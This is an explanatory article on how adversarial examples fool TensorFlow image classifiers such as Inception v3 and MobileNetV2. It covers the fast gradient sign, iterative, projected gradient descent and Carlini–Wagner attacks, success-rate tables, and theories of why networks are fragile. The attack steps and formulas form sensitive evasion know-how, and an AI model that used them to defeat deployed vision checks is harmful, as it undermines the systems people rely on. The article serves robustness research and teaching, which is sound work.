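# How TensorFlow image classifiers are fooled by crafted inputs

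## What counts as fooling a TensorFlow image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. TensorFlow is Google's open-source library for building, training and running such networks. Since 2013 researchers have known that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a network return the wrong label.

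The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies the use of such pictures as an evasion attack. The attacker changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Poisoning attacks, which corrupt the training, are a separate subject.

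### From pixels to a label

A colour image reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each normally a whole number from 0 to 255. Inception v3, a Google network of 2015, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, which makes 268,203 numbers. Its layers reduce these to 2,048 values, and a final layer combines the 2,048 values into 1,000 scores, one for each label on offer. The usual name for these raw scores is logits. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities, which Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, write as

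$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i)}$$

where $x$ is the image and $z_k$ the logit for label $k$. With only three labels and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities come to 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, and the classifier returns the first label.

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 100%, so even a picture of pure static gets a label. When a paper reports that a network gave a wrong label "with 99% confidence", the 99% is that label's share of the total. It does not mean that the network is right 99% of the time on such pictures.

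Training uses a loss, which measures how bad an output is. For classifiers, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. In the three-label example, the loss is 0.14 if the first label is correct and 4.14 if the third is. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss would rise or fall if each number that goes into the calculation changed slightly. During training, the software computes the gradient with respect to the weights and shifts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and shift the pixels to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, and TensorFlow runs it automatically, so an attacker can use the same software that trains the network.

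### ImageNet and the standard networks

The 1,000 labels come from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted by hand. *Training Convolutional Networks with Web Images* (2018) puts its size at up to 14 million images in almost 21,000 categories. Most research uses a smaller part of it, drawn from a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this part as having 1,000 categories, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images for testing.

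Szegedy and colleagues reported that, with no attacker present, Inception v3's top label was wrong for 21.2% of the images in that test, and its top five labels did not include the right one for 5.6%. The network has fewer than 25 million weights, a small number for its accuracy at the time. *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018) introduced a still smaller network of the same name, designed for phones. It reduces arithmetic by filtering each channel of the image data separately before mixing the channels.

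Both networks are available as pretrained models, which anyone can download with the weights already learned. A developer who wants to tell apart twelve kinds of mushroom, for example, rarely trains a network from scratch. It takes fewer resources to fine-tune a pretrained model, which means replacing its last layer and training it a little further. This matters for security because an attacker can learn a good deal about a private model from the public model it was built on.

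### TensorFlow and its relatives

In *TensorFlow*, Abadi, Agarwal and colleagues (2015) describe the library as an interface for expressing machine-learning algorithms, together with the software that runs them on anything from a phone to hundreds of machines. Google released it as open source in November 2015. Version 2.21.0 came out in March 2026. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.21*, Kuppala and Witcher (2026) wrote that Google would limit its work on TensorFlow to security and bug fixes, dependency updates, and critical fixes from the community. They pointed developers to Keras 3, JAX and PyTorch for new work in generative AI.

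Several other names recur in the experiments:

- Keras is a simpler programming interface for defining and training networks. For years most people met it as the front end of TensorFlow, but from version 3.0 it also runs on other libraries.
- TF-Slim is an older layer of shorthand over TensorFlow. *InceptB* (2018), a paper on recognising traditional Bengali games, notes that Google's Inception code uses it.
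- TensorFlow Hub is a repository of pretrained models for download and fine-tuning.
- TensorFlow Lite is the compact file format and runtime (the program that executes a finished model) for phones and small devices.

Google announced on 4 September 2024 that TensorFlow Lite was now called LiteRT, and said the old product had reached more than 100,000 apps on 2.7 billion devices (*TensorFlow Lite is now LiteRT*, 2024). The files keep their .tflite extension and format. According to Google's developer documentation, the old packages still work, but only LiteRT gets new features. With version 2.20, the TensorFlow team (2025) announced that it would remove the tf.lite module from TensorFlow and continue development in a separate repository.

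These changes make it harder to say which classifiers are TensorFlow classifiers. LiteRT also runs models built in PyTorch or JAX, so a .tflite file in a recent app doesn't show which library was used to train the model. The same is true of a Keras model from the last few years.

### How large a change, and to which label

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, give the usual formal definition. Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $\hat y(\cdot)$ the label that the classifier returns. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

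$$d(x',x)<\epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \hat y(x')\neq\hat y(x)$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two images and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, a limit that the experimenter sets in advance. The definition compares two outputs of the same classifier and never mentions the true label. If the classifier had the original wrong, an alteration might even correct it, and for this reason many experimenters attack only images that the model labels correctly to begin with.

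Two distances dominate. Write $r=x'-x$ for the list of changes to the individual pixel values. The max-norm is the largest single change, and the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length:

$$\|r\|_\infty=\max_i|r_i| \qquad\qquad \|r\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}$$

The max-norm and the L2 norm can rank the same two alterations in opposite orders. Raising all 268,203 values of an image of Inception v3's size by one grey level produces a change with a max-norm of 1 and an L2 norm of about 518. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 produces a change of 255 in both norms. The second change is much larger by the max-norm, where 255 is the maximum possible, but smaller by the L2 norm. A budget is therefore ambiguous unless the paper names its norm. The paper must also state the pixel scale, since many programs first convert pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, where a max-norm budget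 of 8 grey levels becomes 0.031.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue for the max-norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An 8-bit image file discards any detail finer than one grey level, so a classifier should give the same label to two images that differ by less than that at every point. This argument covers only very small budgets. Neither norm matches human perception closely, and some attacks drop the budget altogether. Stickers and printed patches are plainly visible, and Wiyatno and colleagues call them inconspicuous rather than imperceptible, since a passer-by may see them without finding them suspicious.

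The attacker's goal also varies. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce one wrong label, $t$, which the attacker chose beforehand. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) expresses the targeted version as a search for the image with the lowest loss for label $t$ among all images within the budget:

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathcal L(\theta,x',t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

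with $\theta$ standing for the weights. ImageNet makes the distinction important, because many of its categories are near neighbours. Wiyatno and colleagues mention the Siberian husky and the Alaskan malamute, two wolf-like dogs that a person might confuse as well. An untargeted attack that turns one into the other counts as a success, though hardly anyone would be alarmed by it. Turning a dog into an aeroplane is harder and says more about the classifier.

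### What the attacker knows

In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by how much the attacker knows. They define a white-box attack as one where the attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's responses to queries, which may be a full list of scores or only the winning label. Grey-box attacks are everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights, or has the model and its weights but not the training data.

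That last example fits poorly with most work on images, because computing a gradient requires the model's structure and weights but not its training pictures. Wiyatno and colleagues therefore define white-box access as complete access to the model's architecture and parameters, a narrower definition that suits image classifiers better. By that standard, anyone who downloads Inception v3 has white-box access to it. So does someone who extracts a complete model from a phone app in a form that allows gradients, even without knowing which photographs the developer used. Knowing only which public network the developer fine-tuned is grey-box knowledge.

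Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests as a way to examine a system against the worst case, though the tests may seem unfair to the defender because real attackers often have less access to the model. Adversarial examples also often transfer, meaning that a picture made to fool one model fools another. An attacker who can't see inside the target model can therefore do the white-box work on a substitute.

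### Two numbers that are easy to confuse

Papers report results either as accuracy under attack, the share of attacked images that the model still labels correctly, or as attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The two figures don't necessarily add up to 100%, as the following invented example shows.

Suppose a classifier labels 80 out of 100 test images correctly. An attacker alters all 100, trying to make the classifier label them "toaster". Of the 80 images it had labeled correctly, 20 are still correct and 60 are now wrong, including 24 labeled "toaster". The 20 images it had wrong from the start stay wrong, with labels other than "toaster".

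| What the experimenter counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Untargeted success, all images | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Untargeted success, only images correct beforehand | 60 of 80 | 75% |
| Targeted success, only images correct beforehand | 24 of 80 | 30% |

All four figures describe one experiment. The second is the least informative, because an attacker who changed nothing would still score 20% on it. With Inception v3, that attacker would score 21.2%, the model's ordinary error rate on ImageNet. A success rate is therefore informative only if the paper states which images it counted and what it took as success.

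### Where the discovery came from

The idea of fooling a classifier with crafted inputs is older than today's neural networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace early cases to 1988 and to 2004 work on linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to find such inputs, one led by Battista Biggio and the other by Christian Szegedy at Google.

The Google group named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They picked a wrong label and searched for the change with the smallest L2 norm that would produce it. Solving this exactly is too hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusted the weighting until the network gave the wrong label. They attacked AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. In the paper's best-known figure,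 the network classifies every altered picture as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two grey levels.

Random noise is much less effective at fooling a classifier than a crafted change. When researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. It got none of the adversarial digits right, although the adversarial change was roughly a sixteenth as large as the noise.

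A year later Goodfellow and colleagues produced what became the field's best-known picture. GoogLeNet, the forerunner of Inception v3, had correctly labelled a photograph as a panda. They then applied the fast gradient sign method, moving every pixel value up or down, according to the sign of the gradient, by the smallest step in an 8-bit image. GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon with high confidence. Both papers appeared before Google released TensorFlow.

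### A fault in the library, in the model, or in the method

That order of events suggests that TensorFlow did not create the problem. A flaw in the library would be a programming error, such as one that lets a malformed file crash the program or run a stranger's code on the machine. Engineers can fix such an error in a new release, and it falls under TensorFlow's security policy. The NIST taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of the model and leaves attacks on the platform to conventional cybersecurity.

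A flaw in one trained model is different. Suppose every husky in a developer's training photographs is on snow, and the model then labels any dog on snow a husky. TensorFlow has done the arithmetic correctly, but the model's weights are bad. Better photographs would fix that model, and models trained on other data would not have the flaw.

Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for every network they studied, and some of the pictures also fooled networks with a different design or entirely separate training data. Digits altered to fool one small network caused 20.3% errors on a second, and digits altered to fool the second caused 6.6% errors on the first. Larger random noise caused no errors on either. An adversarial picture is therefore largely specific to the model it was made for, although all the networks were susceptible. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that plain linear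 classifiers are susceptible too, and Wiyatno and colleagues also list decision trees and other older methods.

"TensorFlow classifier" identifies the software that ran the network but doesn't explain why the network made an error. Inception v3 and MobileNetV2 also exist in PyTorch, and with the same weights and input, the two libraries should compute the same scores, apart from rounding. An experiment on Inception v3 counts as a TensorFlow case only if the paper or its code names TensorFlow.

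## How is a fooling image computed, and why does so small a change work?

An attacker with white-box access to a classifier must search the images within the budget for one that gets a wrong label, if one exists. Trial and error is impractical because there are too many candidates. With ε = 2, each of the 268,203 numbers in an image for Inception v3 can take five values (unchanged, or one or two grey levels up or down), so the number of candidate images has about 187,000 digits. The gradient makes the search fast because one run of backpropagation computes which way to move every pixel value.

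### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which turned the panda into a gibbon, takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by treating the loss as a straight-line function of the pixels close to the original image. Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small change $\eta$ then raises the loss by roughly the sum of each value's slope times its change:

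$$\mathcal L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\approx\mathcal L(\theta,x,y)+\sum_i g_i\,\eta_i$$

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while no $\eta_i$ exceeds ε in size. Each term involves only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time, going up by the full ε where the slope is positive and down by the full ε where it is negative. The result is

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(g)$$

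and the predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$.

If a picture has only three values, with slopes of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.01, and ε = 2, the method changes the values by +2, −2 and +2, for a predicted rise of 2 × 0.71 = 1.42. The third value contributes only 0.02 of this, yet it moves as far as the others because a max-norm limit applies to each value separately, so moving one leaves the others just as free to move. For the same reason, the perturbation covers the whole picture like faint static. An L2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the best step is proportional to the gradient, and the third value would hardly move.

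In software the attack has five steps:

1. Run the picture through the network and compute the loss for the correct label.
2. Run backpropagation all the way down to the pixels.
3. Throw away the sizes of the slopes and keep the signs.
4. Multiply the signs by ε and add them to the picture.
5. Clip any value that has left the valid range.

TensorFlow's *Adversarial example using FGSM*, a tutorial on the library's website, carries out these steps on MobileNetV2. It loads the pretrained ImageNet weights through Keras, shrinks a photograph of a Labrador retriever to 224 by 224 pixels, and uses TensorFlow's GradientTape to record the calculation and compute its gradient with respect to the image. The attack is a function of a few lines. The output on the page includes log lines from 1 December 2025, so the 2014 method still worked with the library's standard tools eleven years later. The tutorial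 uses one photograph, so it gives no success rate.

MobileNetV2 takes pixel values from −1 to 1, so a change of 1 equals half of the 255 grey levels, or 127.5. The tutorial's three values of ε, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15, are therefore about 1.3, 13 and 19 grey levels. On a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.01 would be about 2.6 grey levels.

### Many small steps

A gradient describes the loss only near the point where the software computed it. After a step of several grey levels on every pixel value, the slopes may be quite different. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, therefore split the step into many small ones and computed a new gradient before each. They called this the basic iterative method:

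$$x_0=x,\qquad x_{N+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_N+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal L(\theta,x_N,y))\}$$

The Clip function pulls each value back if it has moved more than ε from the original or has left the range from 0 to 255. With ε = 4, a value that starts at 100 can end anywhere between 96 and 104, and it can reverse direction between steps if its slope changes sign. The step size α was one grey level. The number of steps was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4 and 20 for ε = 16. This is enough for a value to reach the ε limit with little extra computation.

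Both methods are untargeted, so on ImageNet they often produce a neighbouring breed of dog. For more serious errors, Kurakin and colleagues first look up the label to which the network gives the lowest probability for the clean picture, $y_{LL}$, and then lower the loss for that label:

$$x_{N+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_N-\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\mathcal L(\theta,x_N,y_{LL}))\}$$

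Only the label and the sign in front of α have changed. This is the iterative least-likely-class method, and replacing $y_{LL}$ with any other label makes it a general targeted attack.

Projected gradient descent is the name under which most later work uses the same procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(\nabla_x \mathcal L(\theta,x^t,y))\big)$$

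where $S$ is the set of allowed changes and $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest allowed one. For a max-norm budget that move is simply clipping, so the formula matches the basic iterative method. The difference lies in the start. Mądry and colleagues begin at a random point within the budget and repeat the run from other random points, in case one run ends on a minor peak of the loss.

They found that the starting point hardly matters. Their networks classified MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. They ran the attack 100,000 times from different starting points on each of five test pictures, and the final losses were close together with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than theirs. The conjecture doesn't rule out rare, isolated peaks in the loss that gradients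 don't lead to, and they tested it on much smaller pictures than those in ImageNet.

### A cat becomes guacamole

*A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, an executable notebook by Athalye with file paths dated July 2017, demonstrates an attack on Inception v3. Its code loads the network from TF-Slim with Google's published weights and takes a photograph of a cat that the network labels correctly. It then tries to alter the photograph so that the network labels it "guacamole", changing each pixel value by at most 2/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, or two grey levels.

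In each of the 100 steps, the optimiser adds 0.1 times the gradient of $\log p(\text{guacamole}\mid x)$ to the picture, and the code then clips every pixel value to within two grey levels of the original and to the valid range. Unlike the formula of Mądry and colleagues, this version uses the gradient itself rather than its sign, and it starts from the original photograph.

Every tenth step the program prints the loss for "guacamole". Since the loss is $-\log p$, the probability is $p=e^{-\text{loss}}$:

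| Step | Loss for "guacamole" | Probability of "guacamole" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.19 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 30 | 0.032 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.0089 | 99% |

A network that divided its probability evenly among 1,000 labels would give each 0.1%, which is a loss of 6.9. By step 10, the probability of "guacamole" is well above 0.1%, though still far from the highest. By step 20 it is more than half, and after step 30 it has little room to rise. Athalye reports that the finished picture looks the same as the original.

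The example is limited as evidence because it uses only one photograph and one target label. The code also gives the network the altered picture as fractional numbers, whereas saving it to an ordinary image file would round them to whole grey levels. When Athalye rotated the altered picture by 22.5 degrees, it no longer fooled the network.

### How often the attacks succeed

Kurakin and colleagues tested the three attacks on a pretrained Inception v3 to which they had white-box access, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and budgets (ε) from 2 to 128 grey levels. They measured accuracy over every image, including those the network gets wrong without an attack. At the smallest budget, ε = 2, the fast method halved top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose first label is right, and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%.

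With the fast method, accuracy surprisingly stayed about the same up to ε = 32, then fell to almost zero at ε = 128, where the perturbation can make a picture unrecognisable to people too. The basic iterative method fooled the classifier more often than the fast method at budgets below 48. The least-likely-class method made the classifier mislabel most of the images it had previously got right, even at small budgets.

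That paper plots its results as curves, but the follow-up, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), gives exact figures. For the follow-up, the same three researchers trained their own Inception v3 networks and tested them on the same 50,000 images. A footnote in the follow-up gives the TensorFlow command for one part of the training, while the earlier paper mentions TensorFlow only in connection with a phone app. The table shows top-1 accuracy under attack for ordinarily trained networks.

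| Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The first row comes from a network that was trained for less time, so small differences between the rows aren't meaningful. With the fast method, making the budget eight times as large lowers accuracy by only four points. The single step towards the least likely label is less effective at ε = 16 than at ε = 8, presumably because it overshoots. Repeated steps towards the same label lower accuracy from 78.3% to below 1%.

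Accuracy levels off at about 26% under the basic iterative method, but the least-likely-class method fools the network on nearly all of the remaining pictures within the same budget. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on a network's robustness, since a stronger attack could lower it. The figures count every picture that lost its correct label, whether or not it received the least likely one.

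### The smallest change that works

The attacks so far fix a budget and look for the most damaging picture inside it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem round: they fixed the wrong label and looked for the nearest picture that gets it. "The network returns label $t$" is an awkward condition for an optimiser, as it is either true or false and has no slope. They replaced it with a quantity that falls smoothly to zero as the condition comes true. In the L2 version, the attack minimises

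$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad f(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;0\Big)$$

where $\delta$ is the change and $Z(x')_i$ the logit for label $i$. The function $f$ is the lead that the best other label has over the target.

With three labels and logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the third label as the target, $f$ is 5 − 1 = 4. It reaches zero when the third logit matches the highest of the others. From then on, only the size of the change counts, so the optimiser works on shrinking it. An attack that minimised the cross-entropy instead would keep changing pixels to make the network more confident. An attacker who wants that confidence can replace the 0 in the formula with a negative number, and the search then continues until the target's logit leads by the size of that number.

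The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the best solution is to leave the picture unchanged. If it is too large, the optimiser reaches the wrong label but changes the picture more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to look for the smallest $c$ that still works. They tried seven versions of $f$, and some that used probabilities instead of logits did badly. In those, the gradient was about a millionth near the original picture and about a half near the adversarial one, so no single $c$ suited both.

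The pixels must also stay in the valid range. Clipping after every step confuses some optimisers, so the attack writes each pixel value as

$$x'_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

and searches over $w_i$. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value lies between 0 and 1 whatever $w_i$ is. At the end the attack rounds every value to a whole grey level. With changes this small, rounding can undo the effect, and the attack then adjusts single values until the wrong label returns.

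In the max-norm version of their attack, Carlini and Wagner penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth each time the search succeeds. A penalty on the max norm itself would affect only the largest change, so the optimiser would reduce that change until another became the largest, and then oscillate between the two.

They tested the attacks on 1,000 images that Inception v3 labelled correctly, and compared them with the fast and iterative sign methods. Their description of the set-up includes the network but not the framework. The next table gives the average largest change, converted to grey levels, and the attack success rate. An attack succeeded if the picture received the intended kind of wrong label, however large the change.

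| Attack | Any wrong label | Random target label | Least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, max-norm | 1.0 (100%) | 1.5 (100%) | 2.6 (100%) |
| Iterative gradient sign | 1.0 (100%) | 2.6 (99%) | 7.7 (98%) |
| Fast gradient sign | 1.0 (100%) | 16 (2%) | none (0%) |

The fast method succeeded 100% of the time in the first column, compared with half the time on the 50,000 images, because Carlini and Wagner searched for a suitable ε separately for each picture. If the attacker can choose the length of the step, a single step is enough to produce some wrong label, but it almost never produces a particular one.

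The paper also states that the attack can produce any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of one grey level. Its averages support this for the easiest label, but the average for a random target was 1.5 grey levels, so many pictures must have needed more than the lowest bit. Changes this small are far below what a person would notice.

The average change for a random target had an L2 norm of 0.96, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Changing about 22% of the image's 268,203 values by one grey level each would give the same norm. To produce any wrong label, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a change of 0.32, while DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as if it were linear, needed 0.91. A third version of Carlini and Wagner's attack limits the number of pixels changed instead of the size of the change. For a random target, it had to alter an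 average of 410 of the 89,401 pixels, less than half a percent.

The iterative methods take more computing time. The fast method needs one gradient, while Athalye's example needs 100. Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of $c$ when comparing versions of $f$, although no attack took more than a few minutes. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes their method as stronger but more computationally demanding, and as a common benchmark for judging defences.

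*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) reports a 100% success rate for both the iterative sign method and the Carlini–Wagner attack on all eleven networks tested, including Inception v3, ResNet-50 and MobileNet, the predecessor of MobileNetV2. It is unclear which library ran the networks. The attacks had no fixed limit on the size of the change, so the success rate alone would be weak evidence that the networks are easy to fool. The paper compares the networks by the average size of the change instead.

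### How tiny changes add up

That leaves the question of why two grey levels should matter at all. The oldest explanation still in wide use is the linear one, which Goodfellow and colleagues gave together with the fast method. Consider a single score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i$. A change $\eta$ shifts it by $\sum_i w_i\eta_i$. If the attacker gives every change the same sign as its weight, all the terms are positive, and the shift is

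$$\epsilon\, m\, n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixel values. The largest change to any one value stays at ε however big the image is, but the shift grows with $n$.

If each of Inception v3's 268,203 inputs had a weight of size 0.001 (an invented figure) and ε were 2/255, each input's change would add 0.001 × 0.00784, or about eight millionths, to the logit. Together the changes would add 2.1. In the three-label example with logits of 5, 3 and 1, this would raise the second logit to 5.1, and the second label would become the top prediction, with a probability of 52%.

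Now give each pixel value the same change of two grey levels, but with a random sign. Positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of $n$:

$$\epsilon\, m\sqrt n = 0.00784\times 0.001\times 518\approx 0.004$$

The aligned change is 518 times as effective as the random one, although no one could tell the two apart by eye. For random signs to produce a shift of 2, every pixel value would have to change by almost four times the full range from black to white. This would explain the Google group's result with handwritten digits, where heavy noise did far less harm than a crafted change.

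Several findings support this account. The fast method is exact for logistic regression, a classifier with one weighted sum and no hidden layers. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, about 64 grey levels. At the same ε, a network with hidden layers misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. This ε is very large, and the digits are nearly pure black and white, so the experiment is better evidence that the direction of a change matters than that a small change is enough.

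Carlini and Wagner gradually blended each clean picture into its adversarial version and recorded the target class's logit along the way. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the logit rose in a nearly straight line, with a correlation above 0.9.

A more exact test gave evidence against the linear account. Common networks are built from units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is exactly linear until a unit switches on or off, so the space of possible pictures divides into regions, each with its own linear formula. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) introduced a method that finds every switch along a straight line between two pictures. A clean picture and its fast-method version lay in different regions, whereas they would share one if the linear account were literally true. There were also significantly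 more switches in the attack's direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that the basic assumption of the linear account is false.

That conclusion is right about the strict assumption but probably too strong about the explanation. A path can have many small bends and still climb steadily, which is what a correlation above 0.9 describes. The arithmetic only requires the pixels' contributions to add up on the whole. Linearity explains changes of one or two grey levels well, but it explains larger ones badly. In a linear model, ε = 16 would shift every logit eight times as far as ε = 2, so the fast method should have destroyed the remaining accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy fell by only four points. Mądry and colleagues also found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original picture, which would be expected to lower the loss in a linear model.

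The arithmetic also doesn't explain why training would produce thousands of small weights that respond to patterns people ignore, and a weighted sum is fragile only if it has such weights.

### Where the boundary lies

Geometric accounts are based on the positions of images instead of the sums inside the network. Every image of 299 by 299 pixels is a point in a space of 268,203 dimensions, and the classifier divides this space into 1,000 zones, one for each label. An image is easy to attack if it lies close to the border of another zone. For a linear score that leads by a margin $M$, the distance to the border in the max-norm is $M/\sum_i|w_i|$. With the invented weights from before and a margin of 2, this distance is 1.9 grey levels. In this simple case, the geometric and linear accounts use the same calculation.

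Explanations differ on why the border is so near. An early proposal was that misclassified images lie in tiny pockets scattered through the space, as the rational numbers are scattered among the real ones. Ordinary pictures would almost never fall in a pocket, but a deliberate search would find one. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) notes in its overview that later work undermined this idea by showing that adversarial examples fill dense regions rather than being isolated points.

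Experiments by Mądry and colleagues are consistent with that. Their many runs ended at peaks about as far apart as two random points within the budget, and the directions to them were nearly at right angles, as unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space usually are. Yet on the line between two peaks, the loss stayed well above that of a random point. An attacker can therefore find wrong labels in many directions. They also took these results as evidence against another proposal, that the fooling directions form a limited subspace.

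Wiyatno and colleagues mention the idea that an attack pushes a picture off the manifold of natural images, a thin, curved sheet within the space of all possible images. Photographs have smooth surfaces, edges and shadows, while almost all other arrangements of pixel values look like static. Training uses only points on the sheet, so the network's output just beside it is largely a matter of chance. The idea is plausible and fits the static-like look of most perturbations, but it is hard to test because no one can specify where the sheet is.

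The most mathematical explanation relies on concentration of measure. In many dimensions, nearly all of a body's volume lies close to its surface. The outermost 1% of a ball's radius holds 3% of its volume in three dimensions, but 99.996% in 1,000 dimensions. Some theorists argue from this that if a classifier errs on even a small part of the space of possible images, almost every image is a short distance from an error. Fragility would then be nearly unavoidable for large images.

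Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that such theories often fail to match what networks do in practice. In their own experiments, they made networks much harder to fool by changing only the training pictures, with an ordinary training procedure and images of the same size. That should not have been possible if the number of dimensions alone determined how easily a network is fooled.

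### Patterns that predict the label but are invisible to people

Ilyas and colleagues propose instead that the network is responding to real patterns in photographs. These patterns are faint, and people don't notice them, but they go with certain labels. The network learns to use them in training because they help it classify images correctly. An attacker needs only to overwrite the faint patterns of one label with those of another.

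They define this for a task with two labels, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, for instance a measure of how furry the object is. It is useful if on average it agrees with the label:

$$\mathbb E[\,y\cdot f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

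where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes. A non-robust feature is one that passes the first test and fails the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that cats are labeled +1 and dogs −1, and that ear shape has an average agreement of 0.8 with the label. If the attacker's budget allows a reduction of 0.1, the agreement is still 0.7, so ear shape is robust. Suppose also that a fine texture has an agreement of 0.3, which the same budget can lower by 1, to −0.7. The texture then points to the wrong animal more strongly than it originally pointed to the right one. Ordinary training uses both features because both help predict the label, and it doesn't account for how far an attacker could shift them.

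In the first experiment supporting this idea, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They used a network made robust by adversarial training. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until the network's last internal layer gave nearly the same values for both. The new picture contained what the robust network responds to in the training picture and little else from it. An ordinary network trained on the new pictures did well on the normal test set and withstood attacks to a considerable degree. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the network trained on them was accurate on clean images but had almost no robustness.

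In their other, more striking experiment, they took a picture, say of a dog, chose another label such as "cat", and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network return "cat". They then put the altered picture in a new training set under "cat". To a person, the pictures in this set look mislabelled. A new network trained only on this set still labelled unaltered test images with good accuracy.

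A network trained on these perturbed pictures could recognise real cats, which is hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless noise that happens to upset one network. The perturbation was the only thing in a dog picture that went with the label "cat", so it must have contained something that real cats have too. When the researchers chose the new labels at random, the visible content of the pictures gave the network no help. In a variant, they always replaced a given label with the same other one, so that dog pictures, for example, were always labelled "cat". A network that relied on the visible content would then have given wrong answers on the normal test.

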